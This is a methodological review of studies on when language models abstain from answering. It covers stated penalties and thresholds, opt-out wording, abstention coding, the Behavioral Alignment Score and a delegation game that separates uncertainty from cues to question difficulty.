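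Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to the payoffs. They told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100, and a control condition had no penalty. The questions came from MedQA, GPQA and the school maths dataset GSM8K. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty grew.

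For example, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right would score an average of 0.80 per question at λ = 1 and 0.40 at λ = 5, but −1.6 at λ = 25 and −9.1 at λ = 100. Models trained to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the others. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that has rewarded any answer over no answer, and they train models with penalties instead.

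The case study in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues suggests that this conclusion is too strong. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and followed each question with a statement of the reward for abstaining, using t values of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, so the prompt affected their choices. However, at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. By the formula for U, their accuracy on the questions they answered must have been under 75% at t = 0.75 and under 90% at t = 0.9.

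The models could have done better by using information they were able to produce. In another condition, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. (At t = 0, where abstaining earned nothing, it picked the better answer instead.) This method improved every model's score at every threshold. When Kalai and colleagues tried it without stating any payoffs, it reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

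### Why the studies differ

All three studies found that models answer too often when errors are heavily penalized. Their results differ on whether stated stakes change how often models abstain at all, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

One difference is in the questions. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that has never learned a fact may have some signal that it doesn't know it. On a maths problem, the model can always calculate something, and a mistake in the working may be hard to notice. Models also get most school maths problems right, so their chance of being correct falls below the threshold on fewer questions.

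Wording may matter too. Kalai and colleagues told the models to abstain below a stated probability, whereas the other two studies gave point values and left the models to work out the threshold. But their small check with penalties suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. Moon used the same threshold wording with small open models, which didn't abstain more as the threshold rose, so this wording doesn't make every model respond.

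The models in the Kalai case study are also newer than those Wu and colleagues tested, and much larger than most of Moon's. No study changed the questions, the wording and the models one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

Other results are also mixed. Moon reports that RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that abstention rates barely changed with the stated penalty. Moon also reports that the large models tested by Kumaran and colleagues abstained more as a stated threshold rose, but that GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A threshold that low leaves little reason to decline, so GPT-4o was abstaining too often.

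Almost all of this evidence on commercial systems comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Wilcox and colleagues gave their Arctic questions to current models but never changed the stakes, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models respond to stakes.

### Signs that a model ignores the payoffs

The clearest sign that a model isn't responding to the payoffs is an abstention rate that stays flat as the threshold rises. As the 100-question example showed, the tester first has to confirm that the model's chance of being right falls between the thresholds on some questions. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, it should abstain on the same half at both t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

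A flat abstention rate can also result from a consistent policy based on bad estimates. One of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5 when the prompt named abstention as a reply. If it estimated its chance of being right at below 50% on nearly every question, a consistent policy would not decline many more at 0.9. But it got 32% of the questions right when it had to answer, so it probably had a better than even chance on more than 17 of them. In that case its estimates were at least part of the problem, and a higher penalty could not have revealed much about whether the model responds to payoffs.

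A more specific sign appears only when the tester compares a model's choices on the same question across thresholds. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.5 but answers it at t = 0.75. Declining implies that the model puts its chance of being correct at 50% or less, while answering implies 75% or more, so no fixed estimate fits both choices. Moon checked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and found them in 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, depending on the model, with an average of 13.5%.

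Totals can hide these reversals. If a model declines 20 questions at t = 0.5 and 60 at t = 0.9, it seems to respond well, but it might answer 10 of the original 20 at t = 0.9. A tester therefore has to record the model's decision on every question.

Reversals aren't conclusive either. A stricter threshold might lead a model to think harder and become more confident, so answering could be reasonable. Small changes to a prompt can also flip a close decision. To estimate how often this happens, a tester could reword the prompt without changing the threshold and count the reversals, then see whether changing the threshold produces more. A model can also pass both checks without following the payoffs, for instance by declining everything at every threshold.

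If a model fails, the tester can supply the probability to find out whether the model has trouble applying the threshold. For 50 questions, Moon gave the model its own earlier answer, a probability that the answer was correct (from 20% to 95%) and a threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

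Moon scored how closely models responded to the threshold, with 1 for following the rule exactly and 0 for ignoring the threshold. The twelve small models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described the situation without including a question or answer, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle payoffs better in isolation. Some models seem to have given their own view of the answer about as much weight as the probability Moon stated, so they may have applied the threshold to a different number.

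A model can pass this test and still choose poorly on ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, far above the small models. But when they had to judge their own answers in a format that named abstention as a possible reply, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively.

### One score for many stakes

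A model may do well at one penalty and badly at another, so a tester may want to combine the results. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a Behavioral Alignment Score, which is based on the model's stated confidence s. A hypothetical user accepts the model's answer if s is at least a threshold t, and otherwise treats the model as having abstained. The Behavioral Alignment Score is the model's average score on the penalty scale over every t from 0 to 1.

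For a given s, the user accepts the answer at all thresholds up to s and gets 0 at the others. A right answer earns 1 at each threshold where the user accepts it, which adds up to s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each of them, which adds up to

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

BAS is the average of these values over all questions. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected value is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope in s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s = p, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

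The average depends on which scale the tester uses, even though the two scales agree at any single threshold. On the reward scale, accepting an answer at threshold t gains 1 − t over abstaining if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. The average over all thresholds is s − s²/2 for a right answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to the Brier score, which scores forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability s and the outcome.

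| Stated confidence | Right, penalty scale (BAS) | Wrong, penalty scale (BAS) | Right, reward scale | Wrong, reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.06 | +0.26 | −0.05 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.32 | +0.42 | −0.18 |
| 90% | +0.90 | −1.40 | +0.50 | −0.41 |
| 99% | +0.99 | −3.62 | +0.50 | −0.49 |

BAS penalizes confident errors far more heavily because its penalty scale includes thresholds near 1, where a single error greatly lowers the score. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would make the score minus infinity, so the tester has to cap confidence just below 100%, and the choice of cap can change the result considerably. Log loss, another common measure, penalizes confident errors just as harshly, but it also heavily penalizes low confidence in right answers, whereas under BAS a right answer at 1% confidence adds almost nothing to the score.

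In the 100-question example, a model that reports its true chances of being correct (90%, 60% and 30%) has an expected BAS of 0.37. A model that gives 66% every time is well calibrated but has no sensitivity, and its expected BAS is 0.29. A model that gives 99% every time scores −0.58, even though its answers are just as accurate.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues scored twelve models this way. All twelve had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so a user who relied on their stated confidence would have done worse on average across all thresholds than one who ignored every answer. The larger models scored above zero on MedQA. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and had a BAS of −5.06, while OpenAI's open model GPT-oss got 75.0% right and had a BAS of 0.57. GPT-4o was more accurate than the smallest Mistral model but had a much lower BAS, because it was more confident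 in its wrong answers.

BAS evaluates choices a user could make from the model's confidence. To score the model's own choices, which may differ, a tester can ask the same questions at evenly spaced thresholds, state each threshold in the prompt, and average the points the model earns. The tester should choose the scale and the highest threshold before seeing results, because at t = 0.99 one wrong answer on the penalty scale cancels 99 right ones.

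## Wording the opt-out and counting abstentions

After fixing the payoffs, a tester still has to write the sentence that lets the model decline and decide which replies count as declining. Either decision can change the abstention rate more than the stakes do. For example, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that "It's better to be safe than sorry", which may have caused some of its abstentions on the trivia questions.

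### One line against the threshold

Moon used the same questions to measure the effects of wording and stakes. The twelve small models were three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

In the plain format, a rule such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" followed the question, with a note that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. In the other format, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon ran both formats with no rule and with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon also gave the same prompts to eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of questions that some of the models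 declined.

| | Plain, no rule | Plain, 0.5 | Plain, 0.9 | With line, no rule | With line, 0.5 | With line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (final stage) | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 (final stage) | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Average of the twelve | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

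The line had a much larger effect than the threshold did. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Stating any threshold alongside the line, however, raised abstention from 54% to over 90%. The rule seems to have worked as a general prompt for caution, regardless of the number in it.

Moon also tried other wordings at the same threshold, with these average results for the twelve models.

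| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Plain rule, threshold 0.75 | 20% |
| Points: a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" if the chance of being right is below 75%, with points for each outcome | 35% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Plain rule, plus "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
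| Plain rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The top four wordings describe the same decision, so a model that followed the rule would decline the same questions under all of them. Instead, abstention rates ranged from 10% to 35%, a spread more than four times as large as the change from moving the threshold.

The "I abstain" line names a way to decline and also limits the model to two kinds of reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate these two effects. Naming the opt-out probably matters more, because abstention rose when the prompt permitted "I don't know" without restricting the reply, and fell when it asked for brevity without naming an opt-out. The comparison isn't exact, though, because asking for a few words is a looser restriction than allowing only two kinds of reply.

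The line also improved the models' scores. Without it, at a threshold of 0.75, all twelve scored worse than if they had always abstained, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question on the penalty scale. With it, they gained about 0.03 points per question on average. They were fairly good at choosing which questions to answer, getting 84% of them right, compared with about 47% for questions picked at random. But they answered only 9% of the questions, which kept their score close to the score for answering none.

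The small models had little room to decline more questions with the line, but this ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole result. Four of the other models declined only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line, yet their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. A more serious limit is that all the models are open and fairly small. The frontier models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds, so Moon's finding about thresholds may not apply to them.

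### When the prompt supplies the probability

Even when Moon stated the chance that a model's earlier answer was correct, the small models barely responded to the threshold. Moon fitted a curve to each model's choices, which shows where they went wrong:

$$P(\text{give the answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\operatorname{logit} c \,-\, \operatorname{logit} c^*)}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} c = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

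Here c is the stated probability, c* is the probability at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and β is how sharply it switches between the two. A model that followed the rule would have c* equal to the threshold and a very large β.

For the final version of OLMo 3, the switching point c* was 0.33 with no rule, 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.68 with a threshold of 0.9, while β was just under 1. If the prompt states a 70% chance of being right, the curve predicts that the model will give the answer about 65% of the time at the 0.5 threshold and 52% of the time at the 0.9 threshold. Under the rule, it should always answer at the first threshold and never at the second. Adding a rule with a threshold of 0.5 raised the switching point by 0.22, but increasing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 raised it by only 0.13 more.

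The other families did worse. The final Tulu 3 model's switching point fell from 0.11 to 0.05 as the threshold rose, though both values are below the lowest probability Moon tested. OLMo 2 hardly reacted to the stated probability. OLMo 3 is the most informative case because, unlike Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, it mostly accepted the stated probability.

### Rewards and permission in a commercial model

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions from PopQA, telling it the payoffs were +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. They then made one payoff a hundred times larger without changing the other two. If a right answer earns *a*, a wrong one loses *b* and abstaining earns *g*, answering has a higher expected payoff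 than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (*b* + *g*)/(*a* + *b*).

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, although it should have made the model abstain on nearly every question. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect. Abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should have declined every question, but the figures in the table imply that it still answered about 43% of them.

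This complicates Moon's suggestion that the presence of a reward for abstaining matters more than its size, because only the size changed here. Changing the size may have an effect only when the change is very large. The model may also have treated the large reward as a request to abstain, without calculating anything. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same factor hardly changed the model's choices, which does fit the arithmetic, since the break-even probability stays the same.

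A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects. It cut coverage from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from 99.9% to 70% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B, which declined almost every question.

Other parts of the prompt also affected whether the model answered. The full I-CALM prompt states the payoffs, asks for a confidence figure and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and the share of wrong answers it withheld was 44 points higher than the share of right ones. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25% and the gap fell to 30 points. Collecting confidence ratings in the same prompt as the opt-out may therefore change the abstention rate. Leaving out the principles instead raised the share answered to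 68% and reduced the gap to 38 points, so the principles made the model decline more often and withhold wrong answers slightly more selectively.

### Putting the opt-out among the answers

In a multiple-choice test, the opt-out can be one more answer option. *Knowing When to Abstain*, a study of medical questions, reports that adding an explicit opt-out raised abstention far more than altering the questions did.

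Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that the effect of adding an "Unknown" option depends on the kind of question. When they added it to four sets of four-option questions, three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose it at most 7.4% of the time on any set. On logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion is true or false, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and adding it lowered their accuracy by 19.8 percentage points.

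Models abstained at similar rates whether the extra option was labelled "Indeterminate", "I don't know", or with the random words "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the option and asked the declined puzzles again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers abstention on puzzles the models can solve.

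The results also support a milder conclusion. The models got 79.4% of all the puzzles right before they could opt out, but about 91% of the ones they still answered afterwards, so the puzzles they declined were harder than average. A 66% chance of being right justifies answering if the break-even probability is 0.5, but not if it is 0.75, so without stated stakes it's unclear whether the models should have answered.

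Ling and colleagues also ran a classifier on the models' written reasoning. It labelled the reasoning as reaching the right conclusion in 40.6% of the abstentions and a wrong one in 37.4%. The researchers emphasise the right conclusions that the models failed to give. But if the reasoning was wrong almost as often as it was right, abstaining was sensible. The classifier makes many mistakes, so both interpretations are uncertain.

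"Unknown" is a poor label for a logic puzzle because it can mean either that the model can't work out the answer or that the premises don't determine one. Both sets of puzzles include some whose official answer is "Unknown", though Ling and colleagues left those out of this test. When they asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases was that the puzzle had no answer. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been mistaken claims about the puzzle, not admissions of ignorance. The label in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, "I abstain from answering", is clearer. But clearer wording may not be enough, since "I don't know" worked much like "Unknown" on the puzzles.

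A model that opts out of a question might have got it wrong anyway. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to questions that all had a right answer. SmolLM2-135M, a tiny model, picked that option on 36.5% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but its accuracy fell by only 8 points. This suggests that it would have got about 22% of the declined questions right, roughly the same as guessing blindly among four options.

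In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) compared the effects of instructions and stakes after removing the right option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions. The models could pick a wrong option or reply "ABSTAIN". To make sure that a model knew the answer, Kim and Jung looked at questions it had got right in every run with the right option present. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed the rate of wrong picks by no more than 1.4 percentage points in any of six models.

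The instruction mattered much more. Gemini-3.0-Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the payoffs, 32.5% when it added an instruction about uncertainty, and 9.1% when it included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. For GPT-4.1-nano, the rates were 75.7%, 65.0% and 45.5%.

The weak response to the penalty isn't a failure here. A right answer would have earned 4 points, so the break-even probability rose only from 11% to 33%, and a model that detects that every option is wrong should abstain at any penalty. The effect of the instruction is also understandable, because a model that has worked out the answer as 12 and can't find 12 in the list isn't unsure about the maths, so an instruction to abstain when uncertain doesn't clearly apply. To test self-knowledge, the opt-out should refer to the model's own chance of being right, not to a fault in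 the question.

Where the prompt mentions the opt-out can affect how often models give false answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports results for eleven models on questions with the right answer removed. All eleven had a different rate of false answers when the instructions permitted "none" than when "none" was listed as an option.

### Which replies count as abstentions

When a model picks from a list, the tester can count how often it picks the opt-out. Abstentions are harder to count in free text. If a tester asks who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a model might reply "I don't know", which is a declared abstention. It might instead describe the award and mention some other winners without naming the one for 2010. That is an undeclared abstention, and a search for phrases like "I don't know" would miss it.

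Moon coded every reply in two ways. A grader model, Qwen3-30B, classified each reply as attempting an answer or not, and a fixed rule flagged replies whose first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". In the plain format at a threshold of 0.75, both methods coded the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions. The grader alone coded another 7.7% as abstentions, and the rule alone coded another 1.6%.

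Individual models differed more than these averages show. The final version of Tulu 3 abstained on 5.2% of questions according to the grader and 0.2% according to the rule. For RL-Zero General, a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length, the figures were 20% and 1%.

Coding can also change the score. The final OLMo 3 model lost 0.23 points per question with the grader's coding and 0.54 with a score based on the rule, and Moon attributes most of the difference to coding. Of the 1,000 replies, the rule counted 143 as answers that the grader counted as abstentions. Only 18% of the model's forced answers to those questions were right, so at a penalty of 3 they lowered the average score over the whole test by about 0.33 points per question. The same model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on 40.1% of questions with the grader's coding and 53.7% with the rule. In the other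 three families, this share fell to 2.3% or less with the rule, because the rule found hardly any abstentions.

On 240 randomly chosen replies from the plain format, the grader agreed with the human-checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the rule and 95.4% for a second grader model.

A grader still needs a definition of abstention, and some definitions are very broad. In the grading prompt from *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), abstention can include making assumptions or pointing out problems in the question. Under that definition, "Assuming you mean the IEEE award, it was Sugeno" might count as an abstention, although it gives an answer that the tester could mark right or wrong.

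Abstentions can also contain false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions on questions about things that don't exist, and found that 17.2% contained false or invented information about something related. Such a reply may be a genuine abstention and still mislead the person who asked.

Researchers must also decide how to count unfinished replies. In Moon's 100-question test of OLMo 3 Think, another reasoning model, 17% of replies hit the length limit before finishing at a threshold of 0.75. Counting them as abstentions gave a score of −0.43 per question, and counting them as wrong gave −0.94. Kim and Jung excluded unusable replies. On average, they could use only 76.9% of Qwen3-8B's replies, and the model abstained in 89.0% of those, or about 68% of all its replies.

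Moon's "I abstain" line almost removes the counting problem. With the line, the grader and the rule disagreed in only 0.4% of cases about whether a reply was an abstention. But the line also made the models decline far more questions, so a tester who adds it to make abstentions easier to count also changes how often the models abstain.

### A procedure for the tester

The tester can check for all of these effects by giving the same questions in several conditions.

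1. Write about four versions of the opt-out that describe the same decision, some with points and some with a probability. Choose them before seeing the results and report all of them. If the main test has room for only one wording, as when Kumaran and colleagues chose a prompt for the model Gemma from 20 paraphrases, select it on a separate set of questions.

2. Run every wording at two well-separated thresholds. Compare the effect of the threshold with the spread between wordings. If equivalent wordings differ by 25 points, as Moon's did, a 10-point difference between two prompts with different wordings and different thresholds is poor evidence that the model responds to stakes.

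3. Add a no-stakes control that allows the model to decline but mentions no threshold or points, and a forced-answer baseline. The control shows how much abstention the opt-out produces by itself. With 300 questions, four wordings at two thresholds and these two controls come to 3,000 prompts. When the opt-out is in a list, a version with a meaningless word in its place is a useful extra control.

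4. Rotate the options. With four answers and an opt-out, five rotations put the opt-out in every position once. Ling and colleagues found that its position made little difference, but another model may have a stronger preference. Record the choice in each position, because an average can hide such a preference. Also count how often the model switches from one answer to another when the opt-out appears. *Second Guess* (2026) uses these switches as a sign of uncertainty and treats any changed answer as an abstention, but the model hasn't chosen to decline in those cases.

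5. Write the coding rule before grading. It should cover undeclared abstentions, answers with caveats, replies that decline and then guess, unfinished replies and replies in the wrong format. Label a few hundred replies by hand, drawn from every wording, without knowing which model or prompt produced them. Then check the grader against these labels separately for each wording, since a grader that works well on short replies may fail on long ones.

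6. Report declared and undeclared abstentions separately, and keep excluded replies in the total. Recalculate the main result with a second coding method. If the result changes, give both versions and show some of the replies on which the two methods disagree.

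## Ruling out difficulty cues with a delegation test

Even in a carefully worded test, a model can do well by declining questions that look hard, such as one about an obscure engineering prize, without checking whether it knows the answer. This resembles the reward-learning objection in animal research, except that a language model may have learned these cues to difficulty in training, before the test began.

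There is good evidence that models judge difficulty in this general way. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks before trying them. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones they could answer, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The models' average reply usually predicted a model's accuracy better than its own replies did, even when Moran and Whiting asked that model 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for its own replies.

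If stated confidence is mostly a shared estimate of difficulty, decisions to abstain could rest on the same estimate. Ackerman designed the Delegate Game to test this.

### How the game works

The game starts with a forced-answer baseline. Ackerman used 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. He also converted each set to the other format, making four sets in all. Average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice sets and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer sets, so the models had plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart.

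The game prompt then presents an invented history of 50 other questions from the same set. For each question, it shows the model's own baseline answer without marking it right or wrong. It also shows whether a fictitious teammate got the question right, but not the teammate's answer.

Finally, the model gets a new question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's right answers. If the teammate got 20 of the 50 questions right, the model should answer when its own chance of being right is above 40% and delegate when it is below. The teammate's accuracy plays the same role as the reward for abstaining in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, but the model has to work it out from the history.

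Ackerman expected the teammate to make general difficulty cues less useful, because a question that is hard for everyone is probably hard for the teammate too. Suppose an obscure topic lowers the model's chance of answering correctly from 60% to 30% and the teammate's from 50% to 20%. The model should still answer, because it is still more likely to be right. But the teammate only makes the cues less useful if the model considers that the teammate probably doesn't know either. A model could instead delegate whenever a question looks hard, so Ackerman also measured the cues.

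### Separating uncertainty from difficulty cues

Ackerman used two measures of how hard a question was for a particular model. One was whether the model got it right in the baseline. The other, for models that return token probabilities, was the entropy of its baseline answer, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it gives the four options 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four equally likely options. A model that uses its own uncertainty to decide when to delegate should do so more often when the entropy is high.

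A plain correlation between entropy and delegation isn't enough, because questions that look hard may also produce high entropy. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing what a set of other variables can predict about each. With x as the model's errors, y as its delegation choices and a single cue z, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

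Suppose errors and delegation have a correlation of 0.30, and topic obscurity correlates 0.5 with errors and 0.6 with delegation. The partial correlation between errors and delegation, controlling for obscurity, is then zero, so this cue can account for the whole relationship. If obscurity correlates only 0.2 with errors, the partial correlation is 0.23, and most of the relationship needs another explanation.

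Ackerman controlled for several cues at once. For the science questions, these included the field and how difficult people had rated the question. For the factual questions, they included the topic and the type of answer, such as a person or a number. He also controlled for the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters, which is high in questions full of formulas.

For the most useful control, Ackerman asked each model that returns token probabilities what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, with seven ranges from below 5% to above 80%. He averaged the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This average measures how hard the question seems to that model in general, so it also reflects cues that Ackerman hadn't thought of.

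Controlling for the model's estimate for other people may also remove some real self-knowledge. People who know a fact tend to assume that others know it, and a model might do the same. Its estimate would then partly reflect its own knowledge, and controlling for that estimate would make the model appear less self-aware than it is. The model could also appear more self-aware than it is, because any cue that the controls measure badly can still influence the result.

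### What the models did

For many of the models, the measured cues could not fully explain when they delegated. After the controls, the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and the four question sets. Without controls, a model would get a correlation of 0.3 if half its answers were right and it delegated 35% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer and more capable models generally did better, but the newest in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

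The correlation with entropy was stronger, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. In Ackerman's first report on the game, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied Grok 3's odds of delegating a science question by about 5.2, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.4). An increase of 5.2 times in the odds would raise a 20% chance of delegating to about 56%.

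The models also relied heavily on the cues, which together frequently predicted delegation at least as well as entropy or correctness did, but they often used them badly. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, the models delegated more on questions with that feature even though they were more accurate on them. Several models, for instance, were more likely to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, although their baseline accuracy on these was above average. Other cues were useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persistently delegated questions whose answer was a person, although its accuracy on them was about average.

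The first report also describes a version that told the models which of their earlier answers were right. The models delegated factual questions much more successfully in this version, but their occasional explanations cited the record in the prompt. To test how far this record alone could explain the choices, Ackerman showed it to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether the tested model would get each new question right. Gemini's guesses helped to predict when Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated, although Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal state. Sonnet's baseline correctness still predicted its choices after Ackerman controlled for these guesses and the other cues. Testers who give a model feedback on its answers need an outside judge like this, so it is simpler to leave the feedback out.

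To succeed at the game, the model must also delegate well enough that the team scores higher than either member would by answering every question alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team scored well below its better member, so the model would have done better to ignore its own uncertainty and either answer or delegate every question.

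### When a bias hides the signal

A model can have a usable signal and still get a low team score if it delegates far too seldom or too often. The table shows three hypothetical models with the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.77). Each would get half the questions right alone, and each has a teammate who gets half of any set of questions right.

| | Answers, of those it would get right | Answers, of those it would get wrong | Correlation between answering and being right | Team score |
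|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 65% | 35% | 0.30 | 57.5% |
| Reluctant to delegate | 95% | 81% | 0.22 | 53.5% |
| Hardly ever delegates | 99% | 94% | 0.14 | 51.2% |

All three models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones equally well, but the bias removes most of the team's gain and more than half of the correlation. The measure Ackerman used to detect self-knowledge therefore also depends on how readily the model delegates.

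Ackerman found large biases of this kind. Nearly all the models delegated more to a more accurate teammate, so they took the history into account. But some hardly delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record and the best policy was to delegate everything. OpenAI's models were the most consistent, with a significant bias towards answering in all but one of their tests. Ackerman suspects that this is a habit from training and that it could explain GPT-5's weak results. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, his second report on the game, found the opposite bias in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which delegated too much. The models had much the same biases in a version with no teammate, so the biases probably didn't come from misjudging the teammate.

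To measure the bias, Ackerman weighted each kind of mistake by the teammate's accuracy a. With H and F as the shares of questions a model answers among those it would get right and wrong, the score is

$$B = a\,F - (1-a)(1-H).$$

Positive values mean the model answers too often. With a = 0.5, the three models in the table score 0, +0.38 and +0.47. The score is hard to interpret when sensitivity is poor. A model that tossed a coin for each decision would score +0.40 with a teammate who is right 90% of the time, even though it has no preference for answering. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also calculated a score that weights each mistaken choice by the difference between the model's probability for its answer and the teammate's accuracy.

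In the second report, the results depended heavily on the measure. Of 11 models, eight were significantly more accurate on the science questions they chose to answer than on the whole set, but only two were on the short-answer factual questions. Ackerman also calculated the correlation between answering and baseline correctness, which takes account of the questions a model delegated as well. By this measure, most models showed a significant relationship on all four sets, so the accuracy result alone doesn't show that most of them couldn't judge their knowledge of facts. GPT-4o failed the accuracy test on the factual questions because it answered too many of them, and Claude 3 Haiku failed because it delegated too many.

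Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert in exchange for a points deduction. At the largest deduction, a right answer from the expert scored at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0, so asking always lost points. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often they asked. When there was no deduction, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, judging by the models' confidence, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6.

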